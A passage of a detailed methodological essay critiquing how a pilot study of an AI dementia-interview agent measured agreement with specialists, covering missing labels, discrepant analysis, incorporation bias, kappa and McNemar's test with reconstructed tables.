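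The exclusions also leave much of the agent's output unchecked. By the same reconstruction, 92 of the 208 symptoms the agent found (44%) have no clear specialist finding for comparison. These could be real symptoms that a busy specialist did not establish, which would make them the agent's most useful contribution, or they could be false alarms. The reported specificity of 100% cannot show which, because it comes from 88 other pairs.

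Ambiguous answers need different treatment from symptoms that never came up. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) reviews 110 articles and separates missing results, where nobody recorded anything, from inconclusive ones, where the test gave no clear answer. Leaving out people with intermediate results can make a test look more accurate than it is, because only the clear-cut cases remain. In a dementia interview, vague answers probably come more often from patients who have mild or fluctuating symptoms or struggle to describe them, and an AI interviewer has to be able to handle these patients.

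Breithaupt and colleagues therefore also calculated an ambiguity rate, the share of discussed symptoms for which the answer remained unclear or was never given. For the 21 symptoms they considered most important, the median rate was 13.0% for the agent and 16.7% for the specialists, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). In the first version of the paper, they reported a p-value of 0.084 and called the rates "statistically equivalent". A non-significant difference in such a small study does not establish equivalence, but these figures do not suggest that the agent's conversations were vaguer.

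### Why a six-label kappa cannot exceed 0.56

Keeping all six labels and calculating kappa from all 875 pairs would avoid the exclusions. But the specialists gave the label "absent" only 134 times, so the two interviews can match on "absent" at most 134 times, although the agent gave that label 371 times. Taking the smaller of the two totals for each label gives the largest possible number of matches:

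171 + 134 + 73 + 11 + 1 + 192 = 582

This is 66.5% of the pairs. If the two sets of labels were independent, these totals would produce matches in 23.9% of pairs. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, so the ceiling is:

(0.665 − 0.239) / (1 − 0.239) = 0.56

The ceiling on kappa is reconstructed from the published totals, and it holds however well the agent interviewed. A more thorough agent could have a lower ceiling. If the agent had also asked about the 192 symptoms that its interviews left out, and the patients had denied them all, kappa could not exceed 0.35. An agent that left as many symptoms undiscussed as the specialists did, and otherwise matched their totals, could reach a kappa of 1. A six-label kappa therefore depends heavily on whether the two interviewers asked the same questions, and an agent designed to ask more than specialists do should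 score poorly on it.

De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2019), in *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data*, found a related problem in simulations. They started with complete tables of 100 items rated by two people, deleted some of the ratings and tested how well three versions of kappa recovered the original value. Treating "missing" as an extra category made kappa too low in every case with two rating categories, and the error grew as they deleted more ratings. Dropping the incomplete pairs worked much better, as did Kilem Gwet's version, which counts matches only in complete pairs but also uses the unpaired ratings to estimate chance agreement.

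De Raadt and colleagues recommend dropping incomplete pairs because that is simple and caused little bias, but their simulations do not support doing so at Emory. They deleted between 5% and 30% of a rater's labels, whereas 65% of the specialists' labels were something other than "present" or "absent". When they deleted labels non-randomly, they took them from a single category, and every label in that category was equally likely to be deleted. But a specialist's choice of questions depends on the patient, the suspected disease and the time left, and may depend on how obvious the symptom is.

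### What to do with a gap

A kappa calculated only from complete pairs also doesn't show how many pairs were dropped. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018), which examines ratings of Italian research, makes this objection. Two studies can report the same kappa when one used 90% of its pairs and the other used 26%.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends giving unclear results their own row in the table, and their own column if the reference test can also be unclear. To avoid overstating accuracy, it also suggests an "intention to diagnose" analysis, which counts every unclear result as an error by the test under study. The first version of the Emory paper allows this analysis because it used the specialist as the reference standard and published the label totals. The specialists found 164 symptoms present and 124 absent in 24 patients. The agent's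 interview gave no clear finding for 33 of the present symptoms and 26 of the absent ones. In the figures that follow, Breithaupt and colleagues reported the two percentages in the first row, and the rest are reconstructions.

| If the agent's interview has no clear finding | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | 81% (106 of 131) | 91% (89 of 98) |
| Count it as "absent" | 65% (106 of 164) | 93% (115 of 124) |
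| Count it as an error | 65% (106 of 164) | 72% (89 of 124) |

The sensitivity of 81% covers only cases where both interviews reached a clear answer. The 65% figure is the share of symptoms a specialist would find that are clearly in the transcript, which is closer to what a doctor would want to know before relying on it. It somewhat understates the agent's performance, because an ambiguous passage could still prompt the doctor to ask. The specificity of 72% understates it more and makes little sense here, since an agent that skips a question about falls has not reported a fall. Counting gaps as misses but not as false alarms suits an interviewer better.

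These choices don't address symptoms that the specialist did not discuss. Researchers could count those symptoms as absent, assuming that an experienced clinician would have asked about them if they mattered. Any that the agent found would then count as false alarms. If neither interviewer had asked about delusions, the two interviews would count as agreeing that the patient had none. The assumption is safest for rare symptoms and least safe for common ones, which a specialist may skip because the referral letter already mentions them.

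Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, provide some evidence on reading silence as "no". Six clinicians and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, interviewed simulated psychiatric patients by text. Ten yes/no facts about each patient, such as alcohol use and family psychiatric history, served as the answer key. GPT-4o then filled in a form from each transcript. Some forms gave answers on topics that nobody had raised, five times across the six clinicians' interviews and 21 times across the model's ten. All these answers were negative, and nearly all were correct, because "no" is the usual answer for those facts. A labeller can therefore be right about a patient even when the interviewer found nothing out, and crediting the interviewer for such answers would defeat the purpose of a test of elicitation.

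In the same study, the treatment of gaps reverses the ranking of the clinicians and the language model. The clinicians left 50% of the facts unclear or unaddressed, compared with 22% for the model. When the interviews did yield an answer, it was correct in all 30 cases for the clinicians and in 74 of 78 for the model, so excluding the gaps puts the clinicians ahead, 100% to 95%. Counting each gap as a wrong answer puts the model ahead, 74% to 50%. Six clinicians are too few to support much of a conclusion about clinicians in general, but reporting only one of these comparisons would mislead readers.

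Language models left fewer gaps than clinicians in Shi and colleagues' study but more in the *Benchmarking* study because the tasks were different. Shi and colleagues let the model choose the questions, and it covered more topics. In the *Benchmarking* study, the model read interviews that psychiatrists had conducted, and it required more evidence before giving a label. A validation study that used one language model to interview patients and another to label the transcripts could show both effects, with more symptoms raised and fewer of them counted as settled.

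### Coverage as a separate result

The simplest way to keep gaps in the interviews visible is to report them beside the accuracy figures. For each symptom, Breithaupt and colleagues calculated a not-discussed rate, the share of patients with whom the interviewer never raised it. Across the 21 core symptoms, the median was 13.0% for the agent and 30.4% for the specialists. With 23 pairs in this analysis, those medians correspond to three and seven patients.

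The gap is wider on the full list of 35 symptoms. Based on the totals in the first table, the not-discussed rate is 22% for the agent and 55% for the specialists. This is partly because the team limited the core symptoms to clinically important ones that specialists had discussed in at least 40% of their interviews, which excluded the symptoms specialists most often skipped from the core set.

Breithaupt and colleagues call the comparison "inherently asymmetric" because the agent tries to raise every symptom while specialists select the ones they judge relevant. They therefore report the rates without a significance test, although the conference abstract on the same pilot reports a p-value below 0.01 for its version of the comparison. Leaving out the test is the better choice, because a longer interview with a list will cover more of that list than a shorter one without it, and a small p-value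 could make this look like a finding about quality. As Breithaupt and colleagues note, the specialists may have been right to skip those symptoms, and future studies should test whether identifying the additional symptoms benefits patients.

The two rates also have different causes. A specialist who does not ask about tremor has usually chosen not to, whereas the agent was instructed to cover its whole script. Its gaps arose when it skipped a topic or when an interview ended early, so they measure failure more directly. The agent's median rate was 18.2% when it received its script one topic at a time and 8.3% when it received everything at once. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is in the direction expected from an agent that sometimes skipped topics.

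Specialists have to ask about the missing symptoms to recover the missing comparisons; reporting coverage is not enough. A study could let specialists take the history in their usual way and then use a checklist to ask the patient about every listed symptom that had not come up. At Emory, this would have meant about 19 more symptoms per patient. Even at half a minute each, that would add nearly ten minutes to a 25-minute history, so it would be sensible to restrict the checklist to the core symptoms.

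The checklist introduces its own biases. Specialists who know it is coming may ask less beforehand or follow it from the start. Tired patients may say no to a run of quick questions, much as the first five Emory participants gave very short answers to the agent's original yes/no script. The comparison would also no longer be with "routine specialist interviews", as Breithaupt and colleagues describe theirs. To preserve that comparison, annotators can label the specialist's transcript twice, once up to the start of the checklist and once in full.

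Specialists should ask the patient the remaining questions rather than fill in the checklist from memory. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the form clinicians completed straight after the interview agreed with the form derived from the transcript on 87.1% of the facts. Roughly one answer in eight therefore differed between the clinician's memory and the transcript.

Whichever method researchers choose, they should publish the full table of label pairs, with the agent's six labels down the side and the specialist's six across the top. Totals for each interviewer do not show, for example, how many of the 92 unchecked symptoms the specialist never raised and how many received an ambiguous answer. With all 36 cells, readers can apply their own rule for handling gaps and see how much the results depend on it.

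## Choosing what counts as the correct answer

The choice of reference standard can greatly change an agent's measured sensitivity and specificity. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the Emory agent's reported specificity rose from 90.8% to 100%. The main change was in the reference standard, since the agent was the same and the comparison had gained only one patient.

### Emory's two reference standards

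In the first version of their paper, Breithaupt and colleagues treated the specialist's transcript as correct. In the January revision, they used a consensus reading of both transcripts instead. If a symptom was labeled "present" in one transcript and "absent" in the other, or "ambiguous" in just one, the same annotators reread both transcripts, first separately and then together, to settle on a final answer. If they still could not decide, they recorded the symptom as ambiguous and left it out of the accuracy figures. They did not reread pairs whose labels already matched.

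Neither version prints the table behind its percentages, but the confidence intervals make it possible to reconstruct one. A sensitivity of 83.5% could be 86 out of 103 or 116 out of 139. The paper gives Wilson intervals, which depend on the observed share *p* and the number of cases *n*:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

For 86 out of 103, the interval runs from 75.1% to 89.4%. For 116 out of 139, it runs from 76.4% to 88.7%, which matches the published 76.3% to 88.7% apart from rounding. When *p* is 100%, the lower limit simplifies to *n*/(*n* + 3.84), so the published limit of 95.8% means *n* is 87 or 88. The figures for the two prompting strategies fit 88 better. The same method gives the counts for the first version. All counts in this table are reconstructions.

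| | Specialist as reference: present | Specialist as reference: absent | Consensus as reference: present | Consensus as reference: absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent: present** | 106 | 9 | 116 | 0 |
| **Agent: absent** | 25 | 89 | 23 | 88 |
| **Total** | 131 | 98 | 139 | 88 |
| **Agent matches reference** | 80.9% | 90.8% | 83.5% | 100% |

The January version also reports that sensitivity was 87.6% when the agent received its script one topic at a time (about 64 of 73 symptoms) and 78.7% when it received the whole script at once (about 52 of 66). Breithaupt and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra clarifying questions that the topic-by-topic agent asked. That is plausible, but the difference could also be due to chance, because a simple test on the reconstructed counts gives a p-value of about 0.16, even if every symptom is treated as independent. Results for single symptoms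 are even less certain. Among the 18 symptoms with at least five usable cases, sensitivity ranged from 40% to 100%, and most confidence intervals were more than 40 percentage points wide.

The extra patient does not explain the rise in specificity. The conference abstract by Breithaupt and colleagues also covers 25 patients but keeps the specialist as the benchmark. It reports 82% sensitivity and 91% specificity. That specificity and its published interval of 84% to 95% imply that the agent found roughly ten symptoms that the specialist did not.

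### What became of the nine

In the first version, there were nine pairs in which only the agent had found the symptom. When the annotators re-read such a pair, they could decide that the symptom was present, which made the agent right, or ambiguous, which removed the pair. They could also decide that it was absent, which would have counted as a false alarm, but the January table has no false alarms.

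The totals suggest that most of the nine became correct findings. The agent's correct positives rose by ten, from 106 to 116, and the symptoms that the reference standard counted as absent fell by ten, from 98 to 88, even though the specialists' own "absent" labels rose from 124 to 134. But the totals cannot show what happened to any particular symptom, because the extra patient added new pairs, the annotators also re-read pairs in which one label was "ambiguous", and they may have corrected other labels between versions. Breithaupt and colleagues could settle this by publishing the original labels and the final decision for each pair they re-read.

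Breithaupt and colleagues explain the 100% by stating that no participant reported a symptom to the agent and later denied it to the clinician. This is hard to reconcile with the first version, where nine symptoms reported to the agent were labeled "absent" in the clinician's interview. That label means that the symptom came up and the patient or informant denied it. Perhaps the annotators later decided that some of these denials were mistaken, or that they had misread a transcript the first time. If they decided that a denial was mistaken, the patient had still denied the symptom.

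The SIGDIAL slides by Breithaupt and colleagues give the result more precisely as "zero adjudicated false positives", with a warning that the clinician's interview is not the reference standard. However, the paper's abstract describes an evaluation "against routine specialist interviews". Someone who read only the abstract and the 100% figure could conclude that no specialist's interview had contradicted the agent's.

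### Re-examining only the disagreements

Discrepant analysis, also called discrepant resolution, uses a further test to check only the cases where two tests disagree, and then corrects the results. In the 1990s, researchers often used it to evaluate new DNA-based tests for chlamydia. The new tests seemed to detect infections that the older laboratory methods missed, so researchers could not treat the older methods as fully correct. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, warned that the resulting estimates of sensitivity and specificity are biased upwards, even if the further test is perfect. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, also found that the bias usually favours the new test.

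The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, advises manufacturers against the practice. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) shows the problem with an example of 220 patients who each have a new test and an older, imperfect one. The example also gives each patient's true condition, which researchers in a real study would not know for everyone.

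| New test | Older test | Patients | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The new test finds 44 of the 51 patients with the condition, so its true sensitivity is 86%. Suppose researchers re-examine only the nine patients on whom the tests disagree, and diagnose all nine correctly. They count 46 patients as having the condition: the 40 who tested positive on both tests, five who were positive only on the new test, and one who was positive only on the older test. The new test found 45 of these 46, so its sensitivity appears to be 98%. Its specificity appears to be 100%, but is actually 99.4%. Most of the error in sensitivity comes from the six patients whom both tests missed, because nobody re-examined patients whose results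 matched.

Re-examining only the disagreements can raise agreement but cannot lower it. FDA points out that even "using a coin flip as the resolver" would improve the apparent agreement. If a coin flip settled each of the 34 disagreements in the first Emory table, sensitivity would be expected to rise from 81% to about 90% and specificity from 91% to about 96%. The Emory annotators judged the transcripts carefully, but an improvement after re-reading is not in itself evidence that the new figures are closer to the truth.

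The effect can be sizeable. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, researchers retested only the samples on which their DNA test and the comparison method disagreed. This raised the DNA test's specificity from 88.6% to 93.6% and the share of its positive results that counted as correct from 71.0% to 84.3%. Some of that rise may reflect real errors by the comparison method, but the researchers could not tell how much without also retesting some of the samples on which the two methods agreed.

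At Emory, 195 of the 229 pairs in the first version already matched. Patients who deny a real symptom to both interviewers are much like the six patients in FDA's example whom both tests missed. If ten of the 88 symptoms counted as correctly absent in the January table were really present but undisclosed, the agent's sensitivity would be 78% (116 of 149) instead of 83.5%.

To fix this, FDA suggests also checking some of the agreements, using a method good enough to serve as a reference standard. In its example, researchers could re-examine a random third (57) of the 171 patients who tested negative twice. If they found two with the condition, they would estimate that there were six among all 171. They could check the double positives in the same way and calculate sensitivity from the weighted totals. Re-reading the same two Emory transcripts would not be enough, because a symptom the patient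 hid from both interviewers would not appear in either transcript.

The FDA wrote the guidance for companies seeking approval for diagnostic tests, and it is not binding even on them. A pilot study of an interviewer that gives no diagnosis does not have to follow it. But the arithmetic applies to any comparison of two imperfect sources, and it affects any kappa calculated from the corrected labels.

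### Incorporation bias and the case for consensus

The Emory consensus also has incorporation bias, which arises when the result of the test under evaluation helps to determine the correct answer. One of the two transcripts that determined the correct answer at Emory was the agent's own, so the problem would remain even if the annotators had re-read every pair. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman list incorporation bias among five main biases in studies of test accuracy. FDA's definition of a reference standard excludes it, since such a standard "does not consider the outcome of the new test".

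Letting an annotator decide the correct answer from only the agent's and specialist's transcripts favours the agent's specificity in particular. If a patient describes a symptom to the agent and denies it to the specialist, the description is positive evidence, while the denial could be due to forgetting, embarrassment or a misunderstood question. The annotator will therefore seldom conclude that the symptom is absent, so the agent's finding will seldom be counted as a false positive.

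At the extreme, a rule could count a symptom as present whenever either interview found it. No agent could then have a false alarm, because every symptom it reported would count as correct. Applying that rule to the first Emory table gives a sensitivity of 82% (115 of 140) and a specificity of 100% (89 of 89). The annotators did not use such a rule, but their careful reading produced almost the same figures, 83.5% and 100%. The published specificity is therefore weak evidence about whether the agent's questions ever led a patient to agree to a symptom they did not have.

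There is still a good case for reading both transcripts. Breithaupt and colleagues describe how a patient might deny having hallucinations in both interviews because they don't recognise the experiences as hallucinations. If one interviewer asks in more depth, the patient may describe the experiences in enough detail to leave little doubt. If the agent obtained that description but the specialist accepted the simple denial, using the specialist as the reference standard would mean the agent was scored as raising a false alarm. The consensus reading corrects this error, and it also takes account of anything an informant tells the specialist but withholds from the agent.

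Two interviews also provide more information for the patient's care than one. When the annotators found clinically relevant information that only the agent had obtained, the neurologist among them contacted the treating clinician. The difficulty comes from using the combined information to score one of the interviews that contributed to it.

It is fairer to mark both interviews against the consensus. If every symptom found by either interviewer in the first Emory table was real, the agent found 115 and the specialists found 131, so the agent found 88% as many. Symptoms that both interviewers missed do not affect this ratio, because they would lower both sensitivities by the same proportion. The ratio does depend on the findings being real, and it covers only symptoms on which both interviews gave a clear answer. Breithaupt and colleagues did not report the specialists' sensitivity against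 the consensus, although they could calculate it from their labels.

Andrew Breithaupt, the neurologist who labelled the transcripts, was also the paper's first author and had helped to choose the symptoms. Nothing in the paper suggests that this distorted the labels, but labels from clinicians who had no part in designing the agent would be more convincing.

### An independent panel, a later diagnosis or a test

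A panel of such clinicians could use all the clinical information except the agent's interview to decide which symptoms each patient had. FDA allows experts to construct a reference standard where none exists, if they do so independently of the new test's results and preferably before the study begins. A clinic like Emory's would already have much of this information, because patients complete intake questionnaires and neuropsychological tests at an initial visit. The panel could add medical records and a separate telephone call to the informant.

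Such a panel would avoid incorporation bias, but medical records often omit symptoms that nobody asked about, so the panel would need the option to answer "cannot tell". If it relied heavily on the specialist's notes, it would also repeat the specialist's mistakes.

It is hard to keep the reference diagnosis independent of the agent once the agent's findings reach the clinic. The Emory neurologist was right to call treating clinicians for the patients' sake, but a clinician could have added the agent's findings to the record, where a later panel would see them. The problem was larger in the AMIE study, because the doctors had read the AI's output before the appointment. A future study could log every disclosure and withhold the affected entries from the panel.

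A reference standard based on the final diagnosis, a brain scan or a blood test would depend less on conversation, but it mostly would not establish which symptoms a patient has. Evidence of Alzheimer's disease in the brain does not show whether a patient repeats questions or has become irritable, and a patient can have dementia with Lewy bodies without ever hallucinating. A study that compared symptoms with diagnoses would test both how well the agent elicits symptoms and how well those symptoms predict disease. Diagnosis is a more suitable reference standard for a system that offers a diagnosis, such as AMIE.

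Nine of Emory's 21 core symptoms can be checked more directly. An overnight sleep study can detect sleep apnoea and help to confirm REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which people act out their dreams. A neurological examination can reveal tremor and problems with gait or balance, and cognitive tests can measure memory, language, executive and visuospatial difficulties. A mismatch between these results and the interview does not always mean the interviewer made an error, because a patient may function poorly at home but do well on a test, or have a tremor that nobody has noticed. Delusions, anxiety and irritability have no comparable test, so researchers still need an account from the patient or someone who knows the patient well.

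*Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* used participants' own reports of a clinician's diagnosis as the reference standard. It recruited 303 participants through an online research platform, of whom 248 reported a diagnosis and 55 were healthy controls. GPT-4 interviewed them by text or voice and estimated the likelihood of nine disorders.

Those diagnoses were made before the AI interview, so the AI's conclusions could not influence them. But the paper acknowledges that some participants may have told the AI their diagnosis instead of describing their symptoms, and the AI could have simply repeated it. It also acknowledges that people may misremember or misunderstand what a clinician told them, and that the quality of the original diagnoses is unknown. It recommends adding a separate clinician interview, which the Emory study had.

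The reported accuracy varied widely. Sensitivity and specificity were both 90% for autism, but 63% and 39% for generalised anxiety disorder. The low specificity could mean that the AI diagnosed anxiety too readily, or that many participants had anxiety that no clinician had diagnosed. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.45 for anxiety, which is inconsistent with that sensitivity and specificity. When the two add up to barely more than 100%, a test's results are almost unrelated to the reference standard, so kappa must be close to zero. At least one of the three figures must therefore be wrong or mislabelled.

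### Comparing without a reference standard

If no available source is good enough to count as correct, researchers can report agreement without claiming accuracy. FDA recommends the terms positive per cent agreement and negative per cent agreement. They are calculated in the same way as sensitivity and specificity, but the names do not imply that the comparison method is right. In the first Emory table, the agent's positive per cent agreement with the specialist is 80.9% and its negative per cent agreement is 90.8%. In the other direction, the specialist's agreement with the agent is 92.2% for positive findings (106 of 115) and 78.1% for negative ones (89 of 114). Because the direction makes so much difference, FDA advises researchers to state which calculation they used and to publish the full table.

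With these terms, the first Emory paper would have described the nine findings unique to the agent as disagreements, without implying that they were mistakes. Breithaupt and colleagues would then have had less reason to revise the reference standard.

Latent class models are meant to estimate accuracy when nobody knows the correct answers. They treat the symptom's presence as a hidden (latent) fact and find the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities that best explain the observed results. With two interviewers, there are five unknowns: the prevalence and each interviewer's sensitivity and specificity. A two-by-two table provides only three independent pieces of information, because the fourth cell follows from the other three and the total. Very different estimates can therefore fit the same data perfectly, as these reconstructions from the first Emory table show.

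| Assumption | Agent's sensitivity | Agent's specificity | Specialist's sensitivity | Specialist's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist is always right | 81% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| The agent is always right | 100% | 100% | 92% | 78% |
| Neither has false alarms, and their misses are independent | 81% | 100% | 92% | 100% |

All three rows reproduce the counts of 106, 25, 9 and 89. The last row is close to the January result, but the data give no reason to prefer it to the other two.

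A third source makes the calculation possible. Three yes/no results can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent pieces of information for seven unknowns. This works only if the sources are conditionally independent. Among patients who have the symptom, a miss by one source must not make a miss by another more likely, and the same must hold for false alarms among patients who do not have it.

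The assumption that tests are independent given a patient's true disease status often fails when two tests detect the same thing. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* analyses data from four chlamydia tests, two of which detect the organism's DNA by similar methods. It allows those two to be correlated and treats the other two as independent. Four tests have 16 possible combinations of results, which is enough information to estimate the extra correlation.

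When an agent and a specialist question the same patient, their misses will tend to coincide. A model that assumed their errors were independent would treat some of those shared misses as true absences and overestimate both interviewers' sensitivity. A third interview with the same patient would have the same weakness. A sleep study, a physical examination or a separate interview with an informant would be more useful, since each is likely to fail for different reasons.

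Even with more sources, researchers can seldom verify a model's assumptions, and models that fit equally well can give very different estimates of accuracy. The FDA therefore recommends reporting the results from several models. With 25 patients, the range of estimates would probably be too wide to be useful. In a study of this size, researchers would do better to report agreement with the specialist in both directions and put their remaining effort into independent checks of the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.

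## Calculating agreement on present and absent symptoms

Reporting agreement in both directions takes four percentages, but many readers expect a single number, usually Cohen's kappa for yes/no findings. Neither version of the Emory paper gives a kappa between the agent and the specialists, only the one between the two annotators. Some machine-written summaries give an agent-specialist kappa of 0.82, but that value is not in the paper. The agent-specialist kappa can be calculated from the reconstructed tables.

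### Cohen's formula

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for situations in which, in a line quoted by McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments". The formula is:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is raw agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were independent. In the first Emory table, both interviews found the symptom in 106 pairs and neither did in 89. Only the agent found it in nine, and only the specialist in 25. That makes 229 pairs, and the calculation has three steps:

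1. Raw agreement is (106 + 89) / 229 = 0.852.
2. The symptom is present in 115 of the agent's labels (50.2%) and 131 of the specialist's (57.2%). Independent labels would both be "present" in 0.502 × 0.572 = 0.287 of pairs and both "absent" in 0.498 × 0.428 = 0.213, so expected agreement is 0.500.
3. Kappa is (0.852 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.70.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. In the Emory interviews, the labels differed in 14.8% of pairs. If the labels had been independent, they would have differed in 50.0%. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the first figure to the second, or 1 − 0.30 = 0.70.

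With the consensus as the reference standard, the counts are 116, 0, 23 and 88. Raw agreement is 0.899, expected agreement is 0.502, and kappa is 0.80. Both kappas are reconstructed. As with specificity, kappa rose because the reference standard changed, not because the agent improved.

Kappa assumes that raters are independent, according to the review *Medical Diagnostic Tests*. The annotators who settled the consensus had read the agent's transcript, so the 0.80 partly measures the agent's agreement with itself. The 0.70 is the better estimate of agreement between the two interviews.

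### What "expected by chance" assumes

Expected agreement is the average agreement that would remain if someone randomly shuffled the agent's labels among the 229 pairs. The agent would still have 115 labels of "present" and 114 of "absent", but the average number of matches would depend only on how common each label was.

*Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of course notes, illustrates chance agreement with a panel that judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on 60% to 82.5% of cases. Two members who each called a random half of the cases appropriate would agree on 50%, but if each called a random 80% appropriate, they would agree on 68%. A reader can't tell whether 60% agreement is better than chance without knowing how often the members chose "appropriate".

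McHugh objects that this calculation assumes that raters guess on every item, independently and at rates similar to their actual totals, which people do not do. The objection is fair, because if a patient who has not fallen says so to two interviewers, their ratings do not match by chance. Expected agreement is therefore better understood as a baseline than as an estimate of how many matches occurred by chance.

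Vanbelle and colleagues describe two other baselines, one in which each rater tosses a fair coin and one in which both raters share the same average rate of positive findings. On the first Emory table, both also give a kappa of 0.70, because "present" and "absent" are about equally common there. The choice of baseline matters more when a symptom is rare or nearly universal.

A more serious problem for the Emory figure is that shuffling a pooled table mixes different symptoms. In an invented example, two interviewers each ask 100 patients about memory problems and delusions. Each records memory problems in 90 patients and delusions in 10, but the two interviewers' selections of patients are unrelated. For either symptom alone, they agree on about 82% of patients, the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. In the pooled table, half of all the labels are "present", so expected agreement drops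 to 50% and kappa rises to 0.64. The interviewers agree only that memory problems are common and delusions are rare, which a specialist already knows without interviewing the patients.

The Emory table pools 35 symptoms, so part of its 0.70 may come from differences between symptoms rather than between patients. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the expected matches for each symptom separately and using their sum in the formula. This requires a two-by-two table for every symptom, which readers can't reconstruct from the pooled results.

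### Which interviewer found more

Kappa does not show the direction of disagreement. In every row of the next table, the interviews agree on the same 195 pairs, and only the split of the 34 disagreements between the two directions changes. The second row uses the counts from the first Emory table, and the other rows are invented. Sensitivity and specificity use the specialist as the reference standard.

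| Found only by the specialist | Found only by the agent | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0 | 0.71 | 76% | 100% |
| 25 | 9 | 0.70 | 81% | 91% |
| 17 | 17 | 0.70 | 86% | 84% |
| 9 | 25 | 0.70 | 92% | 78% |
| 0 | 34 | 0.71 | 100% | 72% |

Two agents can have the same kappa even if one misses a quarter of the specialist's findings and the other misses none. Vanbelle and colleagues give a similar example, in which two obstetricians classified 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. Their raw agreement was 85% and kappa was 0.69, almost the same as at Emory. In all three disagreements, the same obstetrician called the recording abnormal and the other called it normal.

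Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, treat this as a separate question, which they call interobserver bias. In their example, two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, classified 149 Winnipeg patients on a four-point scale from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same category for only 43% of patients. Only the Winnipeg neurologist was certain of the diagnosis in 46 patients, and only the New Orleans neurologist was certain in six. Much of their disagreement therefore came from how much evidence each required, which they could have discussed and corrected. Disagreements that are evenly split in both directions are harder to fix because they have no single cause.

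For two raters and two labels, the usual test for such a bias is McNemar's test, which ignores the matches. If neither interviewer tends to find more symptoms than the other, each mismatch is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The 34 mismatches at Emory should then have split about 17 to 17, but they split 25 to 9. The test statistic is:

(25 − 9)² / (25 + 9) = 7.5

This gives a p-value of 0.006. An exact binomial test, which is safer with so few mismatches, gives 0.009. Both p-values are reconstructions, and both suggest that the specialists really did find more.

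However, the test treats the mismatches as independent, although they came from only 24 patients. Suppose one patient who confided only in the specialist accounted for eight of the 25. Without that patient, the split would be 17 to 9 and the exact p-value would be 0.17. Breithaupt and colleagues could check this by counting the mismatches in each direction for each patient. Even if the difference remained, its cause would be unclear because the interviews were always in the same order.

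McNemar's test also does not measure agreement. If two interviews disagreed on 200 pairs, 100 in each direction, the p-value would be 1. The test is not useful on the consensus table either, where the mismatches split 23 to 0. The p-value would be tiny, but the consensus method itself favoured such a split.

### Positive and negative agreement

Raw agreement combines matches on "present" with matches on "absent". To separate them, researchers can calculate positive agreement and negative agreement. If *a* is the number of pairs in which both interviews found the symptom, *d* the number in which neither did, and *b* and *c* the two kinds of mismatch, then:

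positive agreement = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

negative agreement = 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*)

In the first Emory table, the two interviews produced 246 "present" labels in total, and 212 of these matched the other interview, so positive agreement is 86%. Of the 212 "absent" labels, 178 matched, so negative agreement is 84%. With the consensus reference, positive agreement is 91% and negative agreement is 88%.

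Positive and negative agreement are easy to confuse with the FDA's positive and negative per cent agreement, which are calculated as shares of one interview's findings. Positive agreement is the harmonic mean of the two positive per cent agreements, one with each interview as the reference. Like kappa, it stays the same if the agent and the specialist are swapped, so it can't replace separate counts of the symptoms that only the agent found and those that only the specialist found.

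These two measures are mainly useful for detecting poor agreement on one label. If a symptom is rare, raw agreement can be high because both interviewers mark it absent in most patients, even though they seldom find it in the same patients. At Emory, the two figures are close, so the pooled raw agreement of 85% does not hide poor agreement on one label, though it could still hide this for a particular symptom.

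de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, side with doctors who find kappa unhelpful when they want to know how much observers vary. A doctor who reads "hallucinations: present" in a transcript would like to know how likely another interview is to find the same thing. Positive agreement for hallucinations comes close to answering that, whereas a kappa of 0.70 does not.

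### Why missed and invented symptoms have different costs

Breithaupt and colleagues hope that agents will eventually be sensitive enough that clinicians can trust an "absent" finding and spend their time on the symptoms that are present or unclear. The doctor would then have no reason to ask about a symptom the agent missed, so it might never come up again. If the agent wrongly reported a symptom, it would usually take a minute or two of questions for the patient or the informant to correct it.

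The first Emory table suggests that doctors could not yet work this way. The specialist found the symptom in 25 (22%) of the 114 pairs labelled "absent" from the agent's interview, or about one missed symptom per patient. Of the 115 pairs labelled "present", the specialist found the symptom absent in nine (8%).

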